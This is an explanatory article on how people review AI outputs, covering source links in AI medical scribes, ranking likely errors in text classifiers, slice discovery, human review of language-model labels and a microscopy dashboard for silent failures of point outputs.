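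NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* (the staff who handle information governance) allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary as accurate, unless they need them to monitor the tool. If the professional missed an error, the evidence of it may then be deleted. For example, if a patient disputes what the note says about an allergy six weeks later, a transcript kept for 14 days will already have been deleted. Keeping every recording for years would reverse the decision to delete them for privacy, but a hospital could ask a random sample of patients for permission to keep theirs longer. It could then compare the sampled notes with the audio to measure its AI scribe's errors, much as lawyers measure recall.

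### What a link from the note to the recording can show

While the recording or transcript still exists, an AI scribe can link each sentence of the note to the passage it is based on. When the clinician clicks on a sentence, the software opens that part of the transcript or plays the audio.

Lonkar's proposed evidence packet for invoices is a fuller version of such a link. It would help with one of the errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, in which a patient said a problem began "last December" and the scribe wrote December 2025, although the patient's stated age ruled out that year.

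| Part of the packet | Content for this statement |
|---|---|
| Value | December 2025 |
| Exact source passage | "last December" |
| Location | Time in the recording, and who was speaking |
| Conversion rule | The most recent December before the consultation |
| Confidence | The system's estimate, or "unavailable" if it has none |
| Consistency check | Conflicts with the patient's stated age |

Lonkar's packet stores the exact words separately from their interpretation, so a reviewer can tell which is wrong. Here the scribe recognized the words correctly but converted them badly. The packet can also mark a value as absent or ambiguous, which the scribes in the audit often failed to do. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, a scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin when the patient's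 answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A link from "allergic to aspirin" would have taken the clinician to the question and the unintelligible reply.

Whether a link exposes an error depends on where the error arose and on whether the link leads to text or sound.

| Error | Link to the transcript | Link to the audio |
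|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition invents a sentence | Seems to confirm it | Exposes it |
| The language model invents a finding | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| The language model reverses a denial | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| An interpreter mistranslates the patient | Seems to confirm the mistranslation | Exposes it only to someone who knows the patient's language |
| The language model leaves out a diagnosis | No sentence to click | No sentence to click |

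Interpreters' errors get into notes often enough to matter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers put 20 such errors into simulated consultations. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note, and another repeated 12.

A link can also mislead by showing too little of the conversation. If the scribe linked "thumb splint applied" only to the sentence in which the clinician mentioned the splint, the passage would seem to support the note, because the correction came immediately afterwards. The link therefore needs to open a wider stretch of the conversation. A clinician may also accept a link without reading the linked passage. One scribe recorded that the clinician had explained the risks of aspirin, when the clinician had only asked whether a previous doctor had done so. The linked passage would mention aspirin and its risks, so someone glancing at it could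 easily miss the difference.

### Why an omission has no sentence to click

Links start from the sentences in the note, so they help a clinician check what the scribe wrote. A diagnosis the scribe left out has no sentence to link from. According to *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), a clinician can delete a wrong statement on sight, but to repair an omission they must first notice it and then reconstruct the missing information from memory, which is much of the work the scribe was supposed to save.

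Software that checks notes has the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues made a second version of each corrected note by removing, adding or altering one fact, and asked language models to score both versions against the transcript. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Rewording the question or taking a vote among several answers did not make the models usable for finding omissions.

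Reversing the check did help. The software first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both versions missed an omission when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example when a finding was missing from the examination section but the conclusion referred to it.

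The scribe's interface could apply the same reversal by showing the transcript and highlighting the passages that no sentence in the note links to. Much of the highlighted text would be greetings and repetition, which the clinician would have to skip. A ten-minute consultation at 150 words a minute produces 1,500 words, which take about six minutes to read. Highlighting only unlinked passages about symptoms, medicines, allergies and diagnoses would make the review faster, but the software would again be filtering what the clinician sees.

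### What clinicians catch before signing

In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device. Fox and colleagues note that this depends on the clinician's review, but their audit did not measure how many of the errors a clinician would have caught before signing.

Surveys show that clinicians find errors and differ widely in how much they correct. Of 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*. In the same survey, 41% said they correct nearly all of the documentation and 16% said they correct a tenth or less. The survey can't show whether the 16% had better drafts or read them less carefully.

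Experiments with planted errors measure error detection better than surveys do. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This suggests that people don't share language models' particular weakness at detecting missing facts, although the physicians' detection rates could both be low.

Experiments with medical images show how much a wrong suggestion can sway a clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Reviewing a scribe's draft is different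 because the clinician heard the conversation. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI text makes automation bias worse.

Clinicians may also defer to software that reports errors. Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to check possible errors. One judged 29 of 30 to be genuine, and the other judged all 16 to be genuine. Both sets included items that the AI panel had rejected. The researchers concede that they can't tell whether nearly all the items were real errors or whether clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. Also showing the clinicians some correct statements would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

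Clinicians use these drafts to save time, but the evidence is mixed for replies to patients' messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply. Neither result shows whether the doctors who saved time also caught the errors.

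None of these studies compared clinicians who had source links in their drafts with clinicians who had the same drafts without links, so the case for links rests on reasoning about which errors they can expose. Fox and colleagues have released 500 pairs of notes that would suit such an experiment, each pairing a clean note with a copy containing one known error. The clinicians would need to have taken part in the consultation or watched it, because otherwise they would have no memory of it to check the draft against. Researchers could count the errors clinicians caught, the errors they accepted and the correct statements they made wrong, with separate counts for invented and omitted information, and record how often anyone opened a link.

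## Text classifiers: helping users choose which labels to check

A *text classifier* is software that assigns a label to each piece of text, such as a folder for an email or a theme for an interview passage. Checking one label usually takes seconds, much less time than checking a medical note against a recording. But a classifier may assign thousands of labels, and a user with time to check only fifty has to choose which ones.

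*Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) treats this as a software testing problem. It adapts an earlier method for finding spreadsheet errors into WYSIWYT/ML ("What You See Is What You Test for Machine Learning"), a review tool for people who can't program but whose judgement defines the right answer. The paper's example is Adam, an ethnographer who sorts passages of interview transcripts into categories. He trains a classifier to sort the remaining passages as he would, and if it sorts them badly, his research results may be invalid. The classifier's developers can't test it for him, because it keeps learning from his corrections after they deliver it, and only Adam knows how he would have sorted each passage.

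### Four functions borrowed from software testing

Programmers can't test every possible input to a program, so they test a selection and track how much of the program those tests exercise, a measure called *coverage*. WYSIWYT/ML does something similar for a list of labelled messages.

1. It ranks the labels by how likely they are to be wrong and draws attention to the most doubtful ones with a bright green square.
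2. It extends the user's verdicts. When the user marks a label right or wrong, the software gives the same verdict to similar messages that have the same label.
3. It measures coverage, the share of messages with a verdict from either the user or the software, and shows it on a progress bar.
4. It monitors coverage. If the classifier changes its labels or new messages arrive that resemble nothing the user has tested, coverage falls and the user can see which messages need checking.

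*You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) explains coverage with an example of ten messages. The classifier has given nine very similar messages label A and a different one label B. A user who approves only the tenth message covers 10% of the messages, but a user who approves one of the nine covers 90%, because the classifier probably labelled the other eight for the same reason.

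The software decides whether two messages are similar by comparing their words. In the simplest version of the measure it uses, called cosine similarity, each different word counts once:

similarity = words in common ÷ √(words in the first message × words in the second)

Two messages that each contain 20 different words and share two of them have a similarity score of 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. WYSIWYT/ML extends a verdict from one message to another when their score is above 0.05, a threshold set after pilot tests. Real systems often give rare words more weight, but 0.05 is still a low threshold.

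For the ranking, Kulesza and colleagues built three versions of the tool, each with a different way of guessing where the errors are.

The confidence ranking puts the least certain labels first. A classifier usually calculates a probability for every possible label and picks the most probable one. If "cars" gets 30% and "motorcycles" gets 28%, the choice of "cars" is close to a guess. The tool shows the probabilities as a small pie chart, where equal slices mean maximum uncertainty.

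The unfamiliarity ranking starts with the messages that least resemble those the classifier learned from. A drawing of a fishbowl shows how unusual each message is, with more water for more unusual messages.

The word ranking starts with messages that give the classifier little evidence of their topic. The software finds the 20 words that best distinguish the topics ("engine" might be one, if the topics include cars and religion) and ranks messages by how many of those words they contain, starting with messages that contain none.

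### Ten minutes and 200 messages

Kulesza and colleagues tested the tool on 48 people, none of whom had taken more than an introductory computing course. The messages came from four online discussion groups, about cars, motorcycles, Windows computers and Christianity, and the researchers counted a label as correct if it matched the message's original group. A classifier trained on 120 messages labelled 85% of the others correctly, which left about 30 errors in each set of 200. Each person spent ten minutes with each of the tool's three versions and ten minutes with a plain version that had no ranking or automatic verdicts, using a different set of messages each time.

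| Average per person | Confidence ranking | Unfamiliarity ranking | Word ranking | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 30 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Share of errors missed | 59% | 66% | 67% | 78% |
| "How much did it help?", out of 7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Feeling of success, out of 21 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

All three versions did significantly better than the plain one, and the best nearly doubled the number of errors found. That is a large gain for people who had no training in testing and worked for ten minutes, but even with the best version they missed about 60% of the errors.

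The gain looks smaller when compared with random checking. People using the three rankings judged about 55 messages per session. In 55 messages picked at random, they would have seen about eight errors (55 × 15%), so the confidence ranking led them to roughly four more. The plain version also lacked the automatic verdicts, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the ranking alone.

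The gain may have been modest partly because people did not have to follow the ranking. In a follow-up experiment the same year, described in *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues gave another 48 people the confidence version with the messages initially in date order. Those who spent more time with the list sorted by priority found more errors, and the difference was especially large among people working without others' help.

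### An error the classifier was confident about

In the first experiment, the classifier labelled one message "computers" although it came from the religion group. Its subject line was "Mission Aviation Fellowship", the name of a Christian organisation, and its author asked, "Does anyone know anything about this group and what they do?" Of the people who had this message in their set, 19 of 23 found the error with the word ranking, 11 of 25 with the unfamiliarity ranking, and 9 of 24 with the confidence ranking.

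The classifier was confident in its label, so the confidence ranking gave the message a priority of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The message also looked fairly similar to others, which gave it a priority of 0.58. But it contained none of the 20 informative words, so the word ranking gave it the highest priority, 1.00. It was one of the five errors that people found least often, partly because they had to know what the fellowship was.

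A single message chosen afterwards is weak evidence for a general rule, so Groce and colleagues tested the rankings on a larger scale without users, treating the original labels of three text collections as the right answers. They trained two kinds of classifier on discussion messages, Reuters news stories and emails from the energy company Enron, then checked the 5 to 25 labels that each ranking put first. The confidence ranking found the most errors in five of the six combinations of classifier and text collection. One Reuters classifier was wrong only 3.5% of the time, but 63% of the labels this ranking picked were errors.

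The order changed for what Groce and colleagues call "surprise failures", where the classifier is confident and wrong. Users are least likely to suspect these failures, which are the reason Glassman and colleagues distrust confidence scores. The confidence ranking puts them last by design, and it became useless for finding them as the classifier's confidence rose. The unfamiliarity ranking found them significantly more often than random checking did in three of the six combinations, at every level of confidence from 50% to 90%. The word ranking beat random checking in two combinations, but only at some confidence levels.

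Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining the rankings, perhaps with a weighted average. An equally weighted average would have given the fellowship message a priority of 0.57, which might have left it in the middle of the list. Taking the top few messages from each ranking in turn would have shown the message to every user.

Groce and colleagues also simulated what people might do without a tool, such as checking a typical example of each label. This usually found no more errors than random checking, and sometimes fewer, because even a poor classifier gets typical messages right. For example, someone who checks only the most obvious spam in a junk folder learns very little about the filter.

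These tests covered only text, used older classification methods, and treated all errors as equally serious. The rankings also differed much less when real people used them. Surprise failures were too rare in the sets of 200 messages for the researchers to confirm statistically that either alternative ranking helps people find more of them.

### What the automatic check marks hid

In an average session, people judged 55 messages and the software extended their verdicts to another 62, covering 117 of the 200. Kulesza and colleagues checked the automatic verdicts against the discussion group each message came from. The automatic approvals were right 92% of the time, as often as the users' own, and they concluded that people "could safely skip them when looking for bugs".

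That depends on what counts as safe. With 55 automatic approvals per session and an error rate of 8%, the software marked four or five wrong labels as checked. Before testing, 15% of the labels were wrong, so an automatic approval only cut the chance of an error by about half. People's own approvals were wrong equally often and added about four more errors marked as checked. This may be good enough for sorting a hobbyist's messages. In Adam's research, or when a missed message has a legal deadline attached, skipping approved items means accepting errors that now look verified.

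The automatic rejections were much worse. Only 19% were right, hardly better than the 15% a user would get by picking messages at random. This was partly because some users marked a label "maybe wrong" as a reminder to come back to it, and the software copied the mark to similar messages as if it were a verdict. But rejections copied from firm ones were just as inaccurate. Bad rejections do less harm than bad approvals because they send the user to check a message that is fine. There were only about seven per session, so users wasted little time on them.

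Kulesza and colleagues also applied each person's verdicts to a larger collection of 1,448 messages. On average, 55 verdicts covered 623 messages, which they describe as a tenfold return on the user's effort. If the automatic verdicts were as accurate there as in the sessions, around 40 of them would have approved a wrong label.

A high coverage figure can therefore hide errors, and trying to raise it can lead people away from them. In Shinsel and colleagues' experiment, people who sorted by priority found more errors but reached lower coverage, because messages that are hard to classify tend to be unusual, and a verdict on an unusual message extends to few others. The fastest way to fill the progress bar would be to approve typical messages, which are the least likely to be mislabeled.

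Shinsel and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether several people could share the work. Working alone, participants found 12.7 errors and missed 15.8. When they could also see the verdicts of eleven earlier testers, the total found rose to 24.1, leaving 4.1. Because many testers had found the same errors, their combined 110 minutes of work added only about 11 errors, or one for every ten minutes, compared with nearly 13 in the participant's own first ten minutes.

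More testers also meant more chances to approve a wrong label. A single earlier tester had marked an average of 3.1 wrong labels as right. The number rose to 8.2 with six testers, then fell to 6.9 with eleven because more of them had judged the same messages and a majority could outvote a mistake. Some duplicated effort is therefore useful. Shinsel and colleagues suggest directing people to messages on which earlier testers disagreed, but this would put a message that everyone has wrongly approved at the bottom of the list.

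### Keeping the list still

Each verdict a user gives in WYSIWYT/ML can change the classifier's other predictions, along with their priorities and automatic verdicts, because the classifier learns from the labels the user approves. In an early prototype, the list re-sorted itself after each verdict. Messages disappeared from view just after the user had judged them, so the user couldn't see what the verdict had done. Kulesza and colleagues changed the tool to re-sort only when the user clicks a column heading.

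They also added a column showing each message's two previous states, so that users could notice when a label had gone from tested to untested without memorising the list. This matters most for the fourth function, because a classifier that worked well last month can start to fail silently after learning from new examples, and the user needs to see which verdicts no longer apply. The experiment covered only a user's first assessment of a classifier, so it did not test whether people notice such a change.

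At first a single icon showed a message's priority, the reason for it and the verdict. This was too much for one small picture, so the designers gave each its own symbol. Users' verdicts are dark and automatic ones are grey, which shows which messages a person has looked at. Most participants began by reviewing the grey marks, which suggests that they didn't trust them blindly. The designers had decided against a separate way to make notes, and the "maybe wrong" marks showed the drawback of that decision. A simple "come back to this" flag would have let people record doubt without training the software on it.

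### Looking for groups of errors

A ranked list shows errors one at a time. Users can instead look for a *slice*, a subgroup of inputs on which a model does badly, such as short messages or photographs taken in snow. If they can name the subgroup, they can collect more training examples of it or stop using the model on it. *Slice discovery* software searches for such groups automatically by placing similar items close together and looking for clusters with many errors. A person then has to work out what the items in each cluster have in common.

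In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from these clusters, using photographs instead of text. The model had to detect objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computing students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photos and described where they thought the model failed. Some groups came from two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors. The researchers then found new photos that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general.

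| Source of the 20 photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The researchers also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for each.

More worryingly, students could not tell a good group from a misleading one by how many of its photos fitted their description. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, the description was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all groups from the two programs. The three students who looked at each group also often disagreed, with all three giving equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from the two programs.

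Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs mislead people because they select for errors. Suppose a model detects broccoli in 80% of all photos that contain it, and also in 80% of the 200 photos where it is on a pizza. If the software gathers 20 of the 40 pizza photos that the model missed into one group, the user sees only misses on pizza and concludes that pizza is the problem. The group leaves out the 160 pizza photos that the model got right, so the user can't tell from it that the model does no worse on pizza.

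The remedy is to collect all the items that match the description, including those the model got right, before believing it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find every example fitting a description the user supplies. The paper treats slice discovery as a source of ideas about where a model fails and SemSlicer as a way to test them. Several participants in Johnson and colleagues' study had asked for something similar because they wanted to see how the model did on photos outside the group of 20.

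### Checking labels from language models

A large language model can label text from written instructions, without the training examples that Adam's classifier needed. This makes labels easy to produce, but the person who wrote the instructions may still be the only one who can judge them. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly rewrote their instructions for rating the sentiment of tweets about COVID and reviewed either 10 or 50 of the model's labels after each attempt. The researchers told those with 50 that they didn't have to check them all, so they had to choose which labels to check, the problem WYSIWYT/ML was meant to solve.

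Newer tools often use a second language model to select what a person should check. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of English sentences paired with translations into formal logic, which researchers use to test AI systems. Two human reviewers found that 42.5% of the formulas sampled from FOLIO were wrong, as were 42% of those sampled from MALLS, which GPT-4 had written. Brunello and colleagues then used a language model to label each formula as right, wrong or uncertain and propose a replacement where needed, so that people could concentrate on the doubtful ones. They report that people need to review fewer than 20% of FOLIO's entries to bring it to 90% accuracy, but more than 76% if they review without guidance.

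Raising accuracy from 57.5% to 90% means correcting 32.5 of every 42.5 errors, or 76% of them, so a reviewer who picks entries at random has to check 76% of the entries. Human corrections alone can't explain the 20% figure, because reviewing 20% of the entries can raise accuracy to 77.5% at most. The rest of the gain has to come from replacements that the model wrote and nobody checked. These may well improve accuracy overall, since the model rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas, but they need the same caution as WYSIWYT/ML's automatic approvals. Brunello and colleagues also simulated the human review, so their result doesn't show how many errors real reviewers would miss.

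A model that flags too many items saves reviewers less time but misses fewer errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a panel of language models on English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The author judged 500 translations, chosen to include many difficult ones, and found errors in 190. The panel flagged 97.4% of these, but only 64.5% of all the translations it flagged were wrong. A reviewer who checked only the flagged translations would have read about 287 instead of 500 and missed five that contained errors.

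Such methods work only if the checking model has not learned the same mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels for scanned documents, could not use standard software for detecting label errors. That software trains a model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability, which works if errors are rare. In this collection, errors were frequent and systematic because nobody had defined the boundaries between some categories. The model learned the wrong convention and assigned high probabilities to the wrong labels. The audit concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

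However, people may adopt the model's mistakes when they see its labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people read each quote. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When other people saw GPT-4's labels first, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not they knew that the suggestions came from AI. People who saw the suggestions felt more confident. They weren't faster, but they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

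The themes were open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show which labels were better, but it does show that a review of this kind is a poor test of the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against the labels people chose after seeing its suggestions. With the suggestions, the number of quotes labeled "basing decisions on data" also rose from 4 out of 200 to 19, which could lead a health department to misjudge why people got vaccinated. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts, or people who know the community, might be harder to sway than hired crowdworkers.

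Reviewers can avoid this influence by labeling a text before they see the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a procedure that does this and then has an expert review the cases where the human and model labels differ. The model detected some clues that people had overlooked, such as a remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. This procedure takes more human work than reviewing the model's suggestions, because people have to label every text first.

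Keeping the earlier labels also helps. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) followed the procedure of MEGAnno+, a tool that lets reviewers select labels to check by category or other information about the item, and stores the model's original label beside the correction. The original label is a backup output that lets a later reader see how often people overruled the model and in which direction. The study had only 257 research papers to classify, so its reviewers skipped the selection step and checked every paper, including for categories the model had left out. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), in which language models review their own labels or one another's, likewise recorded the first label, the reviewing model's decision and the final label.

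Tools for labelling in bulk still need a way to open single items. *DALL* (2026) is a system in which users write rules that label many texts at once. One of the five people interviewed during its design insisted on being able to check and edit individual labels, even though this is slow with a large collection.

Reviewing only disagreements, as in *WhoSaidIt*, can miss the same kind of error as ranking by confidence. If the person and the model make the same mistake, they agree, and the expert never sees the text. To find these mistakes, the expert would need to judge a random sample of the texts on which they agree, without seeing the labels, as in the chicken case.

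## Microscopy: checking an output that only the next program reads

People can read a label or a medical note. Some software also produces output that goes straight into another program, and people judge that output by the readable results that come with it. If the readable results are right but the output passed to the next program is wrong, people have no cue to check it.

Mohinta and Cardona (2026), in *Spatial Action Review*, present a dashboard for this problem in electron microscopy. Their example is finding mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, in images of tissue.

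1. A model that handles both images and text receives a small square of an image and a multiple-choice question, such as whether it contains a mitochondrion or how many there are. A scientist reads the answer.
2. In a separate request, the same model receives the same square and returns the coordinates of one point for every mitochondrion it can see.
3. Another program uses the points, for example to outline the mitochondria or to choose an area for a further image.

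Mohinta and Cardona's companion paper, *Adapting Open-Weight MLLMs to Generate Point Prompts for Electron Microscopy Segmentation* (2026), describes the third step for microSAM, a program that outlines whatever lies at a given point. MicroSAM draws one outline per point and drops any that largely repeats an earlier one. A mitochondrion without its own point may therefore get no outline, and a point that misses produces an outline of something else, but a scientist who has read only the correct answer won't know about either error.

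### Hits, passes and silent failures

The dashboard scores the points against images whose mitochondria already have outlines. A mitochondrion counts as hit if at least one point falls inside its outline, and the score for a region is:

object recall = mitochondria hit ÷ all annotated mitochondria in the region

The points pass if object recall is at least 0.5. The answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible combinations. The table shows how often each occurred in the main test. In that test, Qwen3-VL, a freely available model given extra training on microscope images, processed 541 regions.

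| | Points pass | Points fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | "Aligned pass": 124 (22.9%) | "Silent failure": 148 (27.4%) |
| **Wrong answer** | "Action-only pass": 107 (19.8%) | "Blocked": 162 (29.9%) |

Other researchers combine the scores for the two outputs into one number. *VISTAQA* (2026) tests models on answering a question and marking the evidence in the image. It takes the geometric mean of the two scores, so a zero on either makes the total zero. This stops a good answer from making up for badly marked evidence, but it also gives a silent failure the same score as a case where both outputs are wrong.

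The term "blocked" is optimistic, because Mohinta and Cardona assume that anyone monitoring the answers will already see that these are wrong. That is true in a test with an answer key, but a scientist in a laboratory who reads "three" for a region with four mitochondria may not notice the error without counting them. Many of the 162 blocked cases could therefore also be silent in practice. Altogether, the points failed in 310 of the 541 regions (57%).

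### How little a correct answer reveals

The model answered 272 questions correctly, but its points failed in 148 of those cases (54.4%). The points passed for 45.6% of the correct answers and 39.8% of the wrong ones, a difference of 5.8 percentage points with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +14.7. Because the interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish a link between correct answers and good points, though it doesn't rule out a modest one. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 156 silent failures (272 × 310 ÷ 541), close to the actual 148.

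This is not very surprising, because the two requests demand different things. A model can correctly say that a region contains a mitochondrion after recognising just one, but its points have to hit at least half of them. Some correct answers were also probably lucky. The model scored 50.3% on these questions, and random guessing would have scored 26.3%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, roughly a third of its correct answers were guesses, which are no evidence of whether it can find mitochondria. A model that answers more reliably might show a closer link.

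The audited model was also poor at pointing, with an average object recall of 38.9%, but the task is easier than that figure suggests. The companion paper's test set has the same number of regions from each image collection as the set of 753 from which the 541 come. On that test set, a version of Qwen3-VL trained to point hit 74% of the mitochondria, and a small program built only to detect them hit 96%. The 27.4% rate therefore applies only to the audited model, and a laboratory that needs only the points may do better with a dedicated detector.

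### What the pass mark lets through

A supervisor can change the pass mark, and the dashboard recalculates everything that depends on it. With the mark at 0.70, silent failures rise from 27.4% to 37.9% of regions, and the points fail for 75.4% of the correct answers. The change is large because most regions contain few mitochondria.

| Mitochondria in the region | Hits needed at 0.50 | Hits needed at 0.70 |
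|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

In a region with two or three mitochondria, raising the mark from 0.50 to 0.70 requires the points to hit every one. Mohinta and Cardona call 0.50 a permissive criterion for auditing, not a validated safety threshold. The right level depends on what the next program does. One hit may be enough for a program that chooses an area for a closer image, but a program that counts mitochondria gives a useless result if half are missing.

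Object recall also ignores points that miss every mitochondrion, so a model could pass every region that contains mitochondria by scattering enough points over it. Only 66% of the dedicated detector's points fell on a mitochondrion, compared with 85% for the Qwen3-VL version trained to point. A set of points that passes therefore isn't necessarily safe to use. In the main test, 172 of the 231 sets that passed included at least one stray point. A few of these strays may lie inside long mitochondria, because the dashboard counts strays by distance from a mitochondrion's centre.

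### From the summary to a recorded decision

The dashboard leads a supervisor from the overall figures to single images.

1. A summary panel shows the model, the pass mark and the overall rates.
2. A ledger shows the four combinations with their counts. Selecting "silent failure" limits the review queue to those 148 regions.
3. A grid, which Mohinta and Cardona call the risk map, shows the share of silent failures for each type of question in each image collection. Selecting a cell narrows the queue further.
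4. The image view shows one region with the question, the model's answer, the expected answer, and both the points and the annotated mitochondria drawn on the image. In one example, the answer is correct and all three points miss.
5. The supervisor accepts the points, sends the region to an expert, holds it for a second check under a stricter pass mark, or flags it for work on the model.

The log stores each decision with the time, the object recall, the combination and the pass mark that applied, and changing the pass mark later doesn't alter earlier entries. A manager can therefore search the log for points that somebody accepted even though they had failed. This solves a problem with Lonkar's scheme for invoices, where approving a wrong figure leaves the same entry as approving a right one. But the dashboard doesn't control the next program, so a decision to hold a region doesn't by itself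 stop that program. The decisions are also lost when the session ends unless the supervisor exports them.

Whether these views help anyone find more failures is unknown. Mohinta and Cardona report no study of people using the dashboard and leave its effect on reviewers to future work. Their paper is a preprint, the audited models come from their own related research, and no one else appears to have published a test of the dashboard.

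### Why the map needs counts as well as rates

On the risk map, questions about presence (whether the region contains mitochondria) have the highest failure rates in all three image collections, at 47.1%, 66.7% and 73.7%. A supervisor who looked only at the rates would start with these questions, even though the test included only 42 of them and most of the failures were on other kinds of question. The number for presence below is calculated from the published rates and totals.

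| Type of question | Regions | Silent failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| Location | 349 | 101 | 29% |
| Counting, attributes and relations | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| All | 541 | 148 | 27% |

Reviewing every location question would find 101 of the 148 silent failures, about four times as many as reviewing every presence question, but the reviewer would have to open 349 regions instead of 42. Someone planning the review needs to know both the rate of failures per region opened and the total count of failures to find.

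Counts also show how far to trust a rate. The 66.7% is four regions out of six, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Mohinta and Cardona advise looking at the examples in any cell with fewer than 20 regions, and all three presence cells fall below that.

A high rate on this map doesn't necessarily mean worse points, either. The model receives the same request for points whatever the question, so the type of question mainly affects how often the answer is right. Nearly every region contains a mitochondrion, so "yes" is a safe answer to a presence question. When almost all the answers are right, almost every failure of the points is silent, and the 62% rate for presence is close to the 57% of all regions where the points failed. The low rate for counting, attributes and relations may only mean that the model often got those questions wrong. A supervisor can use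 the map to see where correct answers are most misleading, but a developer who wants to improve the points would need a map of all 310 failures.

### Better answers with more silent failures

Mohinta and Cardona also compared five versions of Qwen3-VL on all 753 regions. Four had extra training on answers, points, or both.

| Extra training | Correct answers | Average object recall | Silent failures |
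|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Answers only | 50.6% | 25.6% | 38.1% |
| Points only | 43.2% | 23.1% | 31.6% |
| Answers, then points | 50.6% | 37.1% | 29.7% |
| Answers and points mixed | 52.9% | 32.5% | 33.5% |

Training on answers alone made the model more accurate but silent failures more common, because each newly correct answer can hide a set of bad points. Training on answers and then on points produced exactly as many correct answers, with a silent failure rate 8.4 percentage points lower, so a laboratory comparing the two versions only on accuracy would see no difference. Across all five versions, the link between correct answers and good points was weak, ranging from −2.5 to +3.6 percentage points, and every interval included zero.

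### The same mismatch outside microscopy

Other researchers have found similar mismatches, but their results depend heavily on what counts as a pass. In *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about objects in satellite and aerial images and had them mark the objects. Under their rules, a single marked ship supports the answer that there are ships, but the answer "ten storage tanks" needs exactly ten marked tanks. The marks failed to support 51% of the worst model's correct answers, but only about 6% of those from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

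That looks far better than the 54.4% in the microscopy test, but the same model's marked areas closely matched only 10% of the objects in question. If Guo and colleagues had required the marks to cover half of all the objects, the model would probably have done much worse. Their rule suits someone who wants evidence for an answer, while Mohinta and Cardona's suits a program that needs every object.

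Newer and larger models have the problem too. *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which a model answers a question and picks the view that supports its answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 54 of 59 answers right but picked the wrong view for 12 of those 54. A system with added verification steps reduced that number from 12 to 5. These figures are rough because the test had so few questions.

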